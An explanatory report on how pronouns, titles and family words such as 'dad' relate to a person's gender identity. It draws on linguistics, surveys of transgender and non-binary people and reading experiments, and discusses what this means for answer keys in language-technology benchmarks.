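# Gender Identity and Ambiguous Gender Reference in the Evaluation of Language Technology

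## What does it mean for a gender term to match a person?

Language technology is software that reads or produces human language, like translation programs, chatbots and search engines. It often refers to people, and in English it can hardly avoid doing so with gendered words, such as the pronouns "she" and "he", titles like "Mr" and family words like "mother". Researchers have built tests that count how often these words don't fit the person, which requires them to decide first what it means for a word to fit.

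A test of this kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of items with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Its answer key, or gold labels, lists the answers that count as correct. People usually write the key by reading each item and recording their own judgement. A system that answers "she" where the key has "he" loses the point, even if "she" is right for the person.

Many benchmarks concern coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. A system that reads "Ana lost her keys" should link "her" to "Ana". Gender is often a clue. Cao and Daumé III (2021), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, give the example "John and Mary visited her mother". Someone labelling that sentence will probably link "her" to Mary, assuming that people named Mary go by "she" and people named John do not. When that assumption is wrong, the link is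 wrong, and any translation or search result that depends on it may be wrong too.

### Identity, expression and sex

Official forms often ask about sex and gender in a single question. The National Academies' *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022), an expert panel's report for the US National Institutes of Health, separates the two. It defines sex as a cluster of bodily traits, including genitalia, chromosomes and hormones. In Western countries, medical staff typically record a newborn as male or female based only on the external genitalia. This is the sex recorded (or "assigned") at birth.

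Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, both, neither or something else. The American Psychological Association's *What does transgender mean?* gives much the same definition and distinguishes identity from gender expression, which is how a person communicates gender to others, for instance through clothes, hair and behaviour. A transgender person's identity differs from the sex recorded at birth, and a cisgender person's corresponds to it. A non-binary person has a gender that is not solely and always man or woman. A gender-nonconforming person, such as a man who wears skirts to the office, departs from what others expect of their gender in dress, manner or role, but this does not change their gender identity.

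Even the outward signs of a transition do not all change together. *Current Challenges for Transgender Parents in an Increasingly Anti-Transgender Sociopolitical Climate* (Goldberg and Sears, 2026) reports a survey of 108 transgender and non-binary parents. Of these, 76 used different pronouns and only 35 had changed their gender marker on documents such as official IDs, so at least 41 used different pronouns without having changed their marker. A clerk reading such a parent's ID and a friend who knows the parent's pronouns could refer to the parent differently, each with some evidence.

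### Four kinds of gender in language

"Gender" also has several senses when it describes words. Cao and Daumé III borrow a scheme from sociolinguistics that separates grammatical, lexical, referential and social gender.

Grammatical gender is a noun class that other words must agree with. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) gives examples from Polish, in which the word for plum is feminine, tomato is masculine and apple is neuter, and verbs and adjectives change form to agree. Inanimate things have no gender identity, so *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for labelling gender in machine translation, excludes them from any test for bias. The class of a noun for a person often matches the person's gender, though the Polish word for "girl" is neuter.

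English is usually considered to have no grammatical gender, so no English sentence is a clean example of it. The closest is "The man reached his destination", where "her" would sound wrong if it referred to the man. In *Pronouns and Gender*, Kirk-Giannini and Glanzberg present this as agreement between noun and pronoun. Cao and Daumé III do not count it as grammatical agreement, but they acknowledge that other linguists disagree.

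Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "mother", "uncle" or "Mrs". A word has it even when it doesn't refer to a particular person. For example, "son" is masculine in "Every son loves his parents", which is why the pronoun is "his".

A word has referential gender when someone uses it to refer to a particular person, as when "she" refers to Ana. "Policeman" has referential gender when the speaker means a specific male officer, but in "every policeman needs to hold others accountable" it refers to no specific officer and has only lexical gender. Referential gender also covers neopronouns, which are newer third-person pronouns such as "xe" or "ze", and singular "they", which refers to one person. Singular "they" makes it hard to infer a person's gender from text because it has two uses. The writer of "A student forgot their backpack" may not know or care what the student's gender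 is, while in "Parker saw themself in the mirror", "they" may be Parker's own pronoun.

Social gender consists of the expectations that a society attaches to men and women, including expectations about their jobs. Many people who hear "My cousin is a librarian" will infer that the cousin is a woman. Neither "cousin" nor "librarian" has lexical gender, and the sentence contains no gendered pronoun, so the inference comes entirely from what the hearer believes about librarians. A system that then calls the cousin "she" may well be right, but it has produced unsupported gendering, which means giving a person a gender that nothing in the text establishes.

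The German word "Mädchen" (girl) shows that a word's grammatical gender, its lexical gender and the gender of the person it refers to can all differ. The word is grammatically neuter because of its diminutive ending. Its lexical gender is female, and people mostly use it for girls, but the idiom "Mädchen für alles" (girl for everything) can refer to a man who does odd jobs.

### "My dad is a nurse. She works nights."

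Suppose that someone writes those two sentences, and take them word by word.

"My" connects the parent to the writer and leaves the gender of both open.

"Dad" has masculine lexical gender. A reader learns from it that the writer calls a parent "dad". Most readers will also conclude that the parent is a man and was recorded as male at birth. Both are reasonable inferences, but the word does not establish either of them or the parent's pronoun.

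"Nurse" has no lexical gender, but its social gender is female, which conflicts with "dad". It does not explain the "she" that comes next, though a hasty reader might think it does, because people's expectations of nurses in general are not evidence about this nurse. The verbs, "is" and "works", have no gender in English. Russian verb forms sometimes vary with the gender of the person under discussion, so a translator may have to make a choice about gender that the English writer never had to consider.

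Kirk-Giannini and Glanzberg suggest, as a rough approximation, that speakers presuppose the gender in a pronoun such as "she", meaning that they take it for granted rather than assert it. "She does not work nights" and "Does she work nights?" both still convey that "she" suits the person, so a listener who answers "no" is responding only to the part about working nights. The approximation fails for pronouns that follow words like "every", because people accept "Every student in the class voted for herself" even when the class includes men.

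Kirk-Giannini and Glanzberg ask what must be true of a person for "she" to suit them, and consider gender, sex and some more complicated property as candidates. Linguists have often said that English pronouns follow "natural gender". *ConGA* cites the linguist Sally McConnell-Ginet, who argues that they instead follow "notional gender", a culture's ideas about sex and gender. On any of these accounts, "she" is both evidence about the dad and a choice by the writer.

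The pronoun "she" is evidence about the dad only if it refers to the dad. The two sentences mention nobody else it could refer to, and night shifts are common in nursing, so the best reading is that "she" is the dad. On that reading, this is a noun-pronoun mismatch, in which someone uses a gendered noun and a pronoun of another gender for the same person. We know from the text only that the writer has a parent who works nights as a nurse, and that the writer calls this parent both "dad" and "she". A likely explanation is that the dad is a trans woman, but other explanations would produce the same kind of wording.

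### Cases that look alike on the page

A writer may misgender a person, by mistake or on purpose. Misgendering means referring to a person with gendered language that does not match their gender identity. When Oxford University Press (2014) announced the verb "misgender" as a new dictionary entry, it defined the word by "the gender with which they identify". Merriam-Webster's entry is vaguer, using "incorrectly" without stating what would make a gender term correct. The standard is ordinarily the person's identity, but some people dispute this. For example, a bill that Tennessee's House of Representatives passed in 2022 used "biological sex" as the standard for a student's pronoun.

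Cisgender people get misgendered too. Cao and Daumé III mention the "Dear Sir" emails that computer science professors of every gender receive. Some misgendering is deliberate, although a "he" typed on principle looks the same as one typed out of habit. Kirk-Giannini and Glanzberg report that Nicholas Meriwether, a professor in Ohio, refused to use a student's preferred pronouns and later won $400,000 in a settlement with his university.

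A family word, however, can differ from a person's gender identity with that person's full agreement. The journalist Susan Faludi's memoir, *In the Darkroom*, is about her father, who had gender reassignment surgery late in life and took the name Stefánie. In Tablet's *Q&A with Susan Faludi*, the interviewer points out that many of Faludi's sentences follow "my father" with "her". Faludi used "she" to honour her father's wishes. She kept "father" because the relationship had never become one between a daughter and a mother, and Stefánie herself, when annoyed, would say "after all, I'm still your father." Later the interviewer asks about taking "him" to an exhibition, and Faludi occasionally says "he" in her own answers. By Stefánie's own account, these masculine pronouns were wrong, even though "father" was right.

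Other families reason similarly. Denise Brogan-Kator's children kept calling her "Dad" because she did not want to seem to be replacing their mother, according to Mombian's *Gender Identity, Parental Identity, and the Parental Titles We Take* (2019). In Autostraddle's *Sharon Shattuck and Project Dad*, the filmmaker calls "mom" off-limits, "since I have a mom". A University of Delaware study of 20 people with a transgender parent is titled *We do still call her dad, we just use feminine pronouns*. For these families, "dad" names a role in the household that did not change when the pronoun did. Some parents also identify with the word themselves. Family Equality's *Going from “Daddy” to “Mommy”* mentions "plenty of transgender women who identify as dads".

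Some families never settle on which terms to use. Shattuck's family "never really nailed down" which pronouns to use. For *Mom, Dad, or Somewhere In Between*, Tabor (2019) interviewed 30 adult children of transgender parents, and most described uncertainty about what the relationship now was. Tabor attributes this partly to a lack of language for such relationships. Even a well-informed annotator has no agreed word to record for a family like that.

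Some men who do drag are "she" while they perform and "he" the rest of the time. *Understanding Drag*, from the National Center for Transgender Equality (NCTE), an American advocacy group, compares this to acting, where nobody keeps using a character's name for the actor after the show. "She" is correct on stage but does not indicate the performer's gender identity. Neither does the costume, since people of any gender do drag. Performers may also choose a pronoun for reasons that have little to do with gender. *He's Here, He's Not Queer* (Verdonk, 2025), a linguistics thesis on televised drag competitions, checked an earlier proposal that calling a drag queen "he" signals criticism. In the seasons of *RuPaul's Drag Race* that Verdonk examined, "he" no longer signaled criticism and may instead have marked a performer as an atypical drag queen.

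A text can also mix gendered terms for one person because the terms that apply to that person have changed over time. Andrea Kelley, in *What About the Kids?*, begins with a phone call from her stepmother in 2010 and adds: "She was my stepfather then". She uses the noun that applied in 2010 and the pronoun that applied when she was writing. Faludi does this too in Michigan Public's *In 'The Darkroom,' A Writer Comes To Grips With Her Dad's Gender* (2016), where she says of her father's youth in Budapest, "She was a wealthy Jewish teenage boy". The article around the interview instead switches pronouns in the middle of a phrase, "his — now her — inner life". Anyone who checked either text for one consistent gender would report errors, but the writers chose those words deliberately.

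A text can accurately quote one person misgendering another. In "The landlord wrote, 'He has until Friday', so Ana rang a lawyer", if Ana is the tenant and a woman, the landlord misgenders her, and a reporter who changed the "he" would misquote the landlord. News stories about misgendering need such quotations, but a program that searched for "he" near Ana's name would count them as errors.

Some people use more than one set of pronouns. DeShanna Neal, a state representative in Delaware, gives "she/they" in Point of Pride's *Voices of Experience*, and is non-binary and "a mom of four". A profile that uses "she" in one paragraph and "they" in the next refers to Neal correctly both times. The word "mom" is not evidence that Neal is a woman.

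Sometimes there is no mismatch, because the pronoun refers to somebody else. "My dad is covering for Ana this week. She works nights." ends just as the earlier example did, but here "she" is most likely Ana, and a reader who links it to the dad has merged two people. The opposite error is to treat one person as two. An earlier version of the coreference paper, Cao and Daumé III's *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (2019), has the fragment "Liang saw herself in the mirror... He...". The grammar ties "herself" to Liang, which makes it less likely that "he" is also Liang. It still could be, since Liang's gender may shift over time or the writer may have misgendered Liang. Slemp and O'Neill, who studied 184 self-introductions by contestants on a television drag competition, quote one that runs "My name is Monique Heart she's the razzle dazzle queen". "My" and "she" refer to the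 same performer, but a system built on the assumption that people refer to themselves only in the first person would treat "she" as someone else.

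## Which pronouns, titles and family words do people use?

Individual cases show which combinations of words occur, but not how common they are. Several surveys have asked transgender and non-binary people which words they use or want others to use for them. None used a random sample, so their percentages describe the people who answered and may be far off for others.

### Pronouns

Much of the detail comes from Gender Census (2025), an annual online survey that Cassian Lodge runs as a volunteer, without institutional backing. The survey is for people who do not fit solely into the category of woman or of man, so it includes non-binary people but not a trans woman who is simply a woman. Lodge promotes it on social media and by word of mouth. The 2025 round had 43,096 usable responses, and 43% of respondents came from the blogging site Tumblr. Three quarters were 30 or younger, and just over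 half lived in the United States. Lodge (2026) opened another round on 13 July 2026, but its results do not seem to be out yet.

Lodge asked people to suppose that everyone accepted all pronouns and found them easy to learn, and then to tick every set they would be happy for others to use. (A set is all the forms of one pronoun, such as "she", "her" and "hers".) The answers are therefore wishes, and some of these people probably hear quite different pronouns at work. People could also tick several words for a sibling, but only one title for use with their name. The five commonest answers to each question were:

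| Pronouns | Title with a name | Word for a sibling |
|---|---|---|
| they: 75.0% | no title: 42.6% | sibling: 83.5% |
| he: 40.6% | Mx: 14.7% | sister: 27.2% |
| she: 34.1% | Mr: 11.0% | brother: 26.8% |
| it: 22.8% | non-gendered professional or similar title: 8.9% | family: 17.2% |
| no pronoun, or the name instead: 14.4% | Ms: 5.6% | sib: 17.1% |

"They" is the best single guess for this group, but a quarter of them did not choose it. About 9% did not want "they", "he" or "she". A third of all respondents accepted at least one neopronoun, but only 8.8% accepted the most common one, "xe". People also typed in 2,259 sets of their own, most of which appeared only once, so no list a programmer drew up in advance would cover everyone.

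The figures also change quickly. "It" rose from 4.4% in 2019 to 22.8% in 2025. Some people are comfortable with "it" only when other queer people use it. Among respondents aged 16 to 20, the share who accept "they" fell from 79.1% in 2020 to 67.8% in 2025, while among those aged 56 to 60 it rose from 37.5% to 69.9%. Anyone relying on the 2020 figures would wrongly assume that the younger respondents are still much more likely to accept "they".

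The Trevor Project's *Pronoun Usage and Mental Health* (2025) covers the 12,174 transgender or non-binary respondents to the organization's 2024 national survey, all aged 13 to 24. The Trevor Project runs crisis services for LGBTQ young people in the United States and recruited respondents through social media advertisements. When asked which pronouns they currently used, 19% gave only "he", 13% only "she" and 15% only "they". Another 13% used "he" and "they", 13% used "she" and "they", and 17% used any pronouns. The remaining 10% used something else, most often "it" or a form of "xe" or "ze".

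At least 43% of these young people used more than one set of pronouns. Only 41% named "they", alone or with "he" or "she". Including everyone who takes any pronoun raises this to 58%, still well below the census figure. Part of the gap probably comes from who answered, since this sample includes trans boys and girls who are not nonbinary. Part may come from the question, because people can be happy with a pronoun in an ideal world but not use it in practice.

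The Trevor Project's categories also leave out some detail. Anyone who wrote in another pronoun went into the last group, even if they had also ticked "she" and "they". The brief describes no group for someone who ticked "he" and "she" but not "all/any". A dataset that stored one such label per person would lose information the person had supplied.

Fewer than half of respondents (46%) said that a lot or most of the people in their lives respected their pronouns. The share was 62% among those who used only "he" or only "she", and 38% among the rest. The pronouns other people use when writing about a young trans person are therefore often poor evidence of the pronouns that person wants. Respondents who reported this respect were less likely to have attempted suicide in the past year (11% compared with 17%). The difference remained after adjusting for age, race, sexual orientation and gender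 identity, though a one-time survey cannot show what caused it.

### People who use several sets

Respondents to the 2025 Gender Census chose 2.2 pronoun sets on average. Two was the usual number for people aged 30 or under, and one for people over 30. Choosing two sets does not always mean that either will do at any time. In the 2024 survey, Lodge asked whether people had rules for the use of their pronouns, and 3,623 people described their own situation in the "other" box (Gender Census, 2024). One respondent was happy with "he" or "they" but preferred "they" on some days. Another didn't mind how often people switched, as long as nobody used one set all the time. Others accepted any pronoun except "she". Lodge could not sort the answers into categories and dropped the question.

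A profile line such as "she/they" lists a person's pronouns but doesn't show when to use each one. Some people use one pronoun at work and another with close friends, and some want the pronoun to match how they are presenting themselves at the time.

Others ask for "mirror" pronouns, meaning that each speaker should refer to them with the speaker's own pronouns. Lodge, who uses "they", would call such a person "they", while a friend who uses "she" would call the same person "she". Two articles about that person could therefore use different pronouns and both be right. A chatbot has no obvious pronoun of its own, so it would need the person's "fallback" pronoun. One reader told Lodge that people with mirror pronouns often have one.

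### Titles and words for relatives

More respondents wanted no title than wanted any particular one. The share wanting "Mx", the best-known gender-neutral title, fell from 34.4% in 2016 to 14.7% in 2025. A newer title, "Mg" (pronounced "mage"), reached 1.7% after a Tumblr post about it went viral, which suggests that the survey's results closely reflect the habits of Tumblr users.

Lodge also asked what a stranger who didn't know the person's name should say. Two thirds wanted no title here either, but 32.4% would accept "sir", about three times as many as chose "Mr", though both words have masculine lexical gender. The form of the question explains some of the difference, because people could tick several answers for the stranger but only one for the letter. Even so, at least a fifth of respondents would accept "sir" from a stranger but didn't choose "Mr" for their post. Among those aged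 30 or under, 37.0% accepted "sir", compared with 18.1% of those over 30.

Most respondents wanted to be called "sibling", which is already an ordinary neutral word in English. Almost equal numbers chose "sister" and "brother", and 5.8% chose both. English has no equally familiar neutral word for a niece or nephew. When Lodge asked people to type in what an aunt or uncle should call them, 16.5% wrote "nephew", 14.5% "niece" and 14.9% "nibling", a neutral word coined in the 1950s.

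People tick far more words than they think to type. "Bro", for example, went from 1.3% as a typed answer in 2024 to 16.1% as a tick-box option in 2025. The numbers above therefore don't show that people want a neutral word for one relationship much more than for the other.

### Why a trans woman may still be "dad"

Words for parents have a longer history within a family, because children often learn them before the parent comes out. In *Children with Trans Parents*, Imrie, Zadeh and colleagues (2020) studied 35 families, nearly all in the UK, most of whom had volunteered through social media. In 28 of these families, the child in the study was born before the parent told others about their gender identity. The children who knew had learned of it at age nine on average, by which time a child has been saying "Dad" or "Mum" for most of their life.

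The Delaware study that takes its title from this usage, *We do still call her dad, we just use feminine pronouns*, was the doctoral work of Kelley, whose stepmother is a trans woman. Kelley's *An Opportunity to Participate in Research on Transgender Parents*, which appears to be the call for participants, was limited to people aged 15 to 30 who had been at least 10 when they learned of the transition and whose transgender parent had stayed with their partner. In many such households, somebody else was presumably already called "mom", and the child had been used to "dad" for at least ten years. One would expect children to keep saying "dad" under these conditions, so the interviews are better evidence of how the usage arises than of how common it is.

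Most of the adult children in Tabor's study described uncertainty about their relationship with their parent, which Tabor calls "role-relational ambiguity". Over the years they found ways to cope, and most were actively trying to redefine the relationship, so the word a person uses for a parent may change as they get older.

Parents who transition do not always welcome being called "mum" or "dad" as before. *Beyond Mum and Dad* (Bower-Brown, 2022) reviews earlier research in which parents who transitioned after having children often kept the role of father or mother because of their biological tie to the child, though some felt a good deal of strain in doing so. The parent in "My dad said she was tired" could be fond of the word "dad" or just put up with it.

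The same thing happens with "mom". In its advice for parents who are coming out, Family Equality mentions "plenty of transgender men whose kids call them 'mom'" and tells families that there is no script. In a Family Equality interview, a woman named Heather says, "my dad came out as transgender when I was 10". A reader can't tell from this sentence whether her dad is a woman or non-binary, or which pronoun her dad uses.

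Nobody seems to have counted how many families change what the children call a transgender or non-binary parent. In 2025, Goldberg and Sears surveyed transgender and non-binary parents about what they had changed, and about 40% went by a different name. The list of possible changes included items as varied as legal names and facial hair, but it did not include what the children call the parent.

### Parents who chose a word from the start

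Parents who come out before they have children have no earlier parental title to keep. Bower-Brown interviewed 13 of them, all living in England. Four were trans women, one was a trans man, and most of the others were non-binary or genderqueer. The group is small, highly educated and mostly white, so it can show the range of what people do but not how common each choice is. The names are pseudonyms, and Bower-Brown also changed any word for a parent that was unique to one family.

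Parents who had given birth did not all call themselves "mum". Jemma, who is non-binary, is not "mum", although doctors and health visitors tend to assume so. Amal, who is genderqueer, had used "mum" for a while, having "earned the right to that title by producing this human", but by the time of the interview felt more comfortable with "daddy". Robin, a trans man, chose "Daddy" because it seemed the default. He had thought about "Papa" because part of him felt that he was not like any other dad.

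People who share a gender identity can also prefer different family words. Kim and her wife are both trans women, but her wife is strongly attached to the idea of being a mother, while Kim thinks of herself more as a parent.

Some families made up a word. Ali's child has always said "Nummy", with an N instead of the M in "Mummy". Charlie, who adopted a seven-year-old, uses "Mamtad", from the Welsh for "mum" and "dad", but found it much harder to introduce than it would have been with a baby. Charlie's child sometimes says "mummy" instead, and Charlie suspects this is partly because it seems like the socially acceptable word.

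Max also adopted children, and was glad not to compete with the people they already called "Mummy". The children now use both "Ma" and "Max". The eldest said "Daddy" for some years, because Max did something athletic in a playground on their first day together and the child concluded that Max must be male.

The 2024 Gender Census gives a rough idea of how popular different words for a parent are. When asked what they would ideally like their children to call them, 30.0% of respondents ticked a nickname based on their first name, 23.9% their first name itself, 21.2% "Dad", 18.2% "Parent", 16.6% "Mom" and 8.7% "Ren", one of the newer words. The sample was so young that most respondents must have been answering about hypothetical children.

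### A name, a role and a claim about gender

One of Bower-Brown's interviews shows the risk of assuming that "mummy" has a single meaning. Finn, a non-binary woman, gave birth to a child who calls Finn "mama" and the other parent "mummy". When the child was crying, a doctor tried to help by saying "look at mummy", and the child looked around for the other parent. The doctor meant the parent who had given birth, but the child used "mummy" as the other parent's name.

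A word used as a name only has to pick out the right person. "Dad is at work" is similar to "Ana is at work", and a child can say it for years without thinking about gender. Lodge distinguishes what children call a parent to their face from how they describe the relationship to others, as in "I'll have to check with my father". The census asked only about the first, which may partly explain why "Dad" was nearly three times as popular as "Father" (7.5%) and "Mom" was well ahead of "Mother" (6.2%), although the words in each pair have the same lexical gender.

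Words such as "mother" and "father" can describe a person's role in a family or in law. In a case that Bower-Brown cites, a UK court held that a trans man who had given birth was legally his child's mother, despite being a man, because the legal term refers to conception, pregnancy and birth. A court report could accurately call him "the mother" and "he" in the same sentence. The law treated some of the trans women in Bower-Brown's study as fathers. "Father" was the wrong word for Erin, but it was her entry on the birth certificate, so her employer gave her paternity leave even though she was breastfeeding.

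For other parents, the word is a claim about gender, or close to one. When Robin's workplace asked whether he would take paternity leave, he felt understood as a man and a dad. Nora, a trans woman who had not carried the pregnancy, and her female partner became "Mummy Nora" and "Mummy Sadie".

These uses can differ within one person's life. Yanniq, who is neither gender, would rather be "father", at least in private, but worried about leaving the child to defend that word to other people. In writing, the same word may be a child's name for a parent, a registrar's category or a parent's statement of identity. A possessive gives a small clue, since "my dad" describes a relationship and "Dad" on its own works as a name, but a reader can't determine the parent's gender from either form.

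### Butch women, drag performers and appearance

There is much less evidence on the pronouns of gender-nonconforming people. In the 2025 census, 36% of respondents ticked "gender non-conforming", and 1,096 typed in "butch", a word for masculine women, especially lesbians. But a butch lesbian who is wholly a woman cannot take the survey, so even a count of those 1,096 people's pronouns would leave out many butch women.

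A respondent to the 2024 survey gives one reason why a gender-nonconforming person might keep using "she". This person did not much care about pronouns, but feared that without "she" others would think them "entirely not a woman". For this respondent, the pronoun conveys something that clothes and hair do not. A non-binary parent in Goldberg and Sears's survey, who has kept their original gender marker, says that outsiders take them for "a 'tomboy' or a masculine female". The two might look alike to a stranger, who would then be wrong about the gender of one of them. A system that inferred gender from a description of someone's haircut would have the same problem.

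The surveys do not count drag performers separately. The right pronoun for a man who is called "she" on stage and "he" at home depends on the occasion, as it does for the census respondents who use different pronouns at work and among friends. A record with one pronoun per person cannot show this.

### What one gendered word shows about another

The census allows a rough check on how well one gendered word predicts another. About 41% of respondents accepted "he", but only 27% ticked "brother", so at least about 14% accepted the pronoun without choosing the noun. For "she" and "sister", the minimum is about 7%. The true figures are probably higher, because some people probably ticked the noun without accepting the pronoun. Some people who didn't tick "brother" may have ticked "bro", so the 14% do not necessarily all object to masculine family words.

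These respondents don't fit solely into one category. In the population as a whole, "dad" surely predicts "he" very well, since most dads are cisgender men. A system that has to choose a pronoun for "my dad" with no other information will usually be right with "he", but that is still a guess. If the writer goes on to say "she", the mismatch is not a reason to change "she" to "he" or "dad" to "mom". Either change would have put errors into Susan Faludi's memoir of her father.

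A family word that is right for one speaker is also less likely than a pronoun to be right for another. A person who asks for "she" generally wants everybody to use it, with exceptions such as the mirror pronouns, but "dad" belongs to a particular relationship. If a daughter calls a trans woman "my dad", a reporter has good reason to write "her dad", but no reason to write "the man" or "Mr".

Readers can conclude even less about a person's gender from neutral words. "Sibling" can refer to a person of any gender, and a reader who infers from "they" that somebody is non-binary is also guessing.

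Matching pronouns and family words also do not show that a text is right. A health visitor's note that called Jemma "mum" and "she" would look consistent, but at least "mum" would be wrong.

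## How do readers take a pronoun that clashes with a name or noun?

The annotators who write an answer key may read the same sentence differently. Given "My mother said they were tired", some people will take "they" to mean the mother, some will assume she meant other people, and some will think the writer made a mistake. Linguists have tried to explain why readers differ, and psychologists have measured how quickly people read such sentences and how their brains respond. Most of this work is on singular "they", so it bears less directly on a noun-pronoun mismatch such as "my dad" and "she".

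### Three grammars of singular "they"

English speakers generally accept "Everyone should turn off their computer when they leave", and people have used "they" in this way since at least the 1300s. They disagree more when "they" refers to a particular person. *Singular they and the syntactic representation of gender in English* (Bjorkman, 2017) described a conservative and an innovative variety of English. Conservative speakers reject "The professor said that they cancelled the exam" when "they" refers to a specific professor, while innovative speakers accept it.

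Camilliere, Izes and colleagues, in *They is Changing*, summarize Bjorkman's explanation that conservative speakers have to mark any specific person as masculine or feminine, and that "they" is incompatible with either mark. Innovative speakers can usually leave the mark out, but words such as "sister" and names such as "Sophia" are already marked for gender, so both groups should reject "My sister went to the store because they needed apples."

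The linguists Konnelly and Cowper (2020) argued that some speakers accept even that sentence. They describe three stages in the spread of singular "they", which *Gender Competition in the Production of Nonbinary 'They'*, a study of how college students use the pronoun, illustrates with sentences like these:

| Sentence | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every student must turn in their homework. | accept | accept | accept |
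| The teacher said they needed a break. (one known teacher) | reject | accept | accept |
| My mother said they were tired. (the mother was tired) | reject | reject | accept |

At Stage 3, speakers can leave gender unmarked for anyone, even someone they have just called "my mother". A Stage 3 speaker could therefore say "My mother said they were tired" about a mother who goes by "she". A Stage 2 speaker might say the same sentence because the mother has asked for "they", but find it awkward. A reader who sees only the sentence can't tell which is the case.

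Camilliere and colleagues tested whether people fall into such groups. They recruited 160 American native speakers of English, aged 18 to 51, through the online platforms Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and analysed the ratings of 148. Each person read sentences such as "The dentist said that they would be coming late to dinner" and rated from 1 to 7 how naturally "they" referred to the dentist. Other versions replaced "the dentist" with "every dentist", "my friend", "the actress", "my sister", "Taylor" or "Sophia".

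When the researchers grouped people with similar ratings, half of their 26 statistical criteria favoured three groups, and no more than three criteria favoured any other number. A group is described here as accepting a use of "they" if its average rating was above the midpoint of the scale. The largest group, with 89 people, accepted "they" for "the dentist" and "my friend" but not for gendered nouns or personal names. A second group, with 43 people, accepted it for "every dentist" but not for any particular person. The smallest group, with only 16 people, accepted it for everyone, including "my sister" and "Sophia". These groups fit Konnelly and Cowper's stages well. However, nobody had told the participants that Sophia uses "they", so a low rating was not a refusal to respect Sophia's pronoun.

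Ratings also depended on how close the person was to the speaker. "They" sounded less natural for "my friend" than for "the dentist", although this effect was only about a third as large as the effect of a gendered noun. Camilliere and colleagues explain it with the linguist Irene Heim's principle that speakers should presuppose as much as they can, given what they are trying to communicate. A speaker who says "they" presupposes less than one who says "he" or "she", so a listener may conclude that the speaker doesn't know the person's gender or considers it irrelevant. That is plausible for a dentist but odd for a sister. They quote a Twitter thread by Leah Velleman, whose parents easily understood "they" for Velleman's non-binary friends but got confused when it referred to Velleman's spouse.

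Closeness lowered the ratings in all three groups. One would expect it to matter less to people for whom marking gender is optional, though a smaller effect would be hard to detect with 16 people.

With the other measures held constant, participants who were 20 years older gave ratings about 0.9 points lower on the seven-point scale. People who were more familiar with non-binary people, or more accepting of them, gave higher ratings. Scores for prejudice against transgender people had no significant effect in the same analysis, so disliking a sentence with "they" is weak evidence of hostility. Attitudes do seem to matter for other choices. *You can't be (gender-)neutral on a moving train* (Bradley, 2024) cites research that links misgendering to attitudes about transgender identities, and the rejection of neopronouns to the belief that there are only two genders.

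### Why one match can be enough

The same reader may accept "she" for one person's dad and stumble over it for another's, so the reader's grammar can't be the whole explanation. The linguist Lauren Ackerman proposed in 2019 that readers represent gender at several levels. Arnold, Mayo and Dong describe three of them in *My pronouns are they/them*. One holds the gender features of words. Another holds the categories a reader sorts people into, which for most readers are male and female, with some space outside both. The third holds details of how particular people express gender, such as their clothes, and the reader builds the categories from these details.

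Ackerman proposes that a pronoun matches a person if it agrees with at least one level of the reader's mental picture of that person's gender. Cao and Daumé III call this the Broad Matching Criterion.

In the earlier example, "My dad is a nurse. She works nights.", "she" clashes with "dad". A family friend who knows the dad as a woman has a match at the level of categories, and a match at one level is enough. A stranger who assumes that every dad is a man has no match at any level and may decide that "she" refers to somebody else. A reader who knows several trans women with children might be quicker to suppose that this dad is a trans woman too.

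The proposal explains well why two competent readers can disagree about the same sentence. It is less useful for predicting how a given reader will interpret it, because with enough background knowledge almost any pronoun could match almost any noun.

### Accepting "they" and still finding it hard

A reader's considered rating may differ from their immediate reaction. *Gender Competition* reviews earlier experiments in which people read "they" faster after "anyone" or "a runner" than after "my nurse" or a name such as "Chloe", and faster after "the cyclist" than after "the mechanic". "Mechanic" has no lexical gender, so readers must have been reacting to its social gender.

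*Singular they in transition* (Chen, Leventhal and colleagues, 2021) measured the brain responses of 78 undergraduates as they read. Their college teaches all students about non-binary identities at orientation and encourages them to give their pronouns. The researchers told the participants that the sentences would refer to people by their preferred pronouns. A typical sentence was "Lillian had just gotten back from vacation, so she felt exhausted", and other versions replaced "she" with "he" or "they". A comparison version began with "Lillian and Paul", so "they" was plural.

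Both "he" and "they" for Lillian led to a larger P600 than the matching versions. The P600 is a positive voltage, here between about 450 and 1,150 milliseconds after the pronoun, which researchers associate with diagnosing and trying to repair a problem in a sentence's structure. Only "he" also led to a reliably larger negative voltage at the front of the head, called an Nref. Researchers think this reflects extra work in finding the person a pronoun refers to, for instance by supposing that the pronoun refers to somebody the sentence has not mentioned. The students apparently found "they" difficult but still linked it to Lillian.

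In a survey after the experiment, 26 students accepted "they" for various named people and 44 rejected it. The brain responses of the two groups did not differ reliably, so people who say a sentence is fine can still have some difficulty reading it.

The groups were small, so acceptance may still make a difference. Across the whole sample, the P600 for "they" was smaller in older students, perhaps because they had spent longer at a college where people use it. After each sentence, the students had to say which gender they associated with the name, which may have kept Lillian's presumed gender on their minds.

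Mansoor, Shenkar and colleagues (2022), in *Processing singular "they" is harder than plural "they"*, did find a difference using a maze task, in which people work through a sentence by repeatedly choosing which of two words comes next. Those who accept "they" for a specific person had less trouble with it than those who don't, but they still read plural "they" faster than singular "they". Together, the two experiments suggest that accepting singular "they" reduces the difficulty only partly, if at all.

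It is unclear why the difficulty persists. Chen, Leventhal and colleagues, in *Processing difficulty with nonbinary they*, report preliminary data from 31 people in which the P600 was no larger for strongly gendered names than for weakly gendered ones. They suggest that readers treat "they" as grammatically plural, so it fits poorly with any single person. Conrod (2022), in *Abolishing Gender on D*, instead attributes the differences between speakers to whether their grammar has a gender feature. Both explanations could be right, since number alone can't easily explain the large effect of gendered nouns on ratings. If number is part of the problem, an annotator who hesitates over "Taylor said they were tired" may not be reacting to Taylor's gender.

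The response to "he" is more relevant to gender mismatches between nouns and pronouns. The instructions allowed the students to conclude that Lillian was a man or simply went by "he", but their brain responses suggest that many of them had trouble working out who "he" was. An annotator who has the same reaction to "my dad" followed by "she" may record two people where the writer mentioned one.

### What changes when readers know the pronouns

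The general notice in that experiment gave no information about Lillian. Arnold, Mayo and Dong tested the effect of introducing specific characters with their pronouns. They showed people pictures of three characters, Alex, Liz and Will. Some participants also read that Alex uses they/them pronouns, Liz she/her and Will he/him, and answered questions to check that they remembered. The rest learned only the names. Everyone then read practice stories such as "Alex went to the store. They bought some milk", so both groups could work out Alex's pronouns from context.

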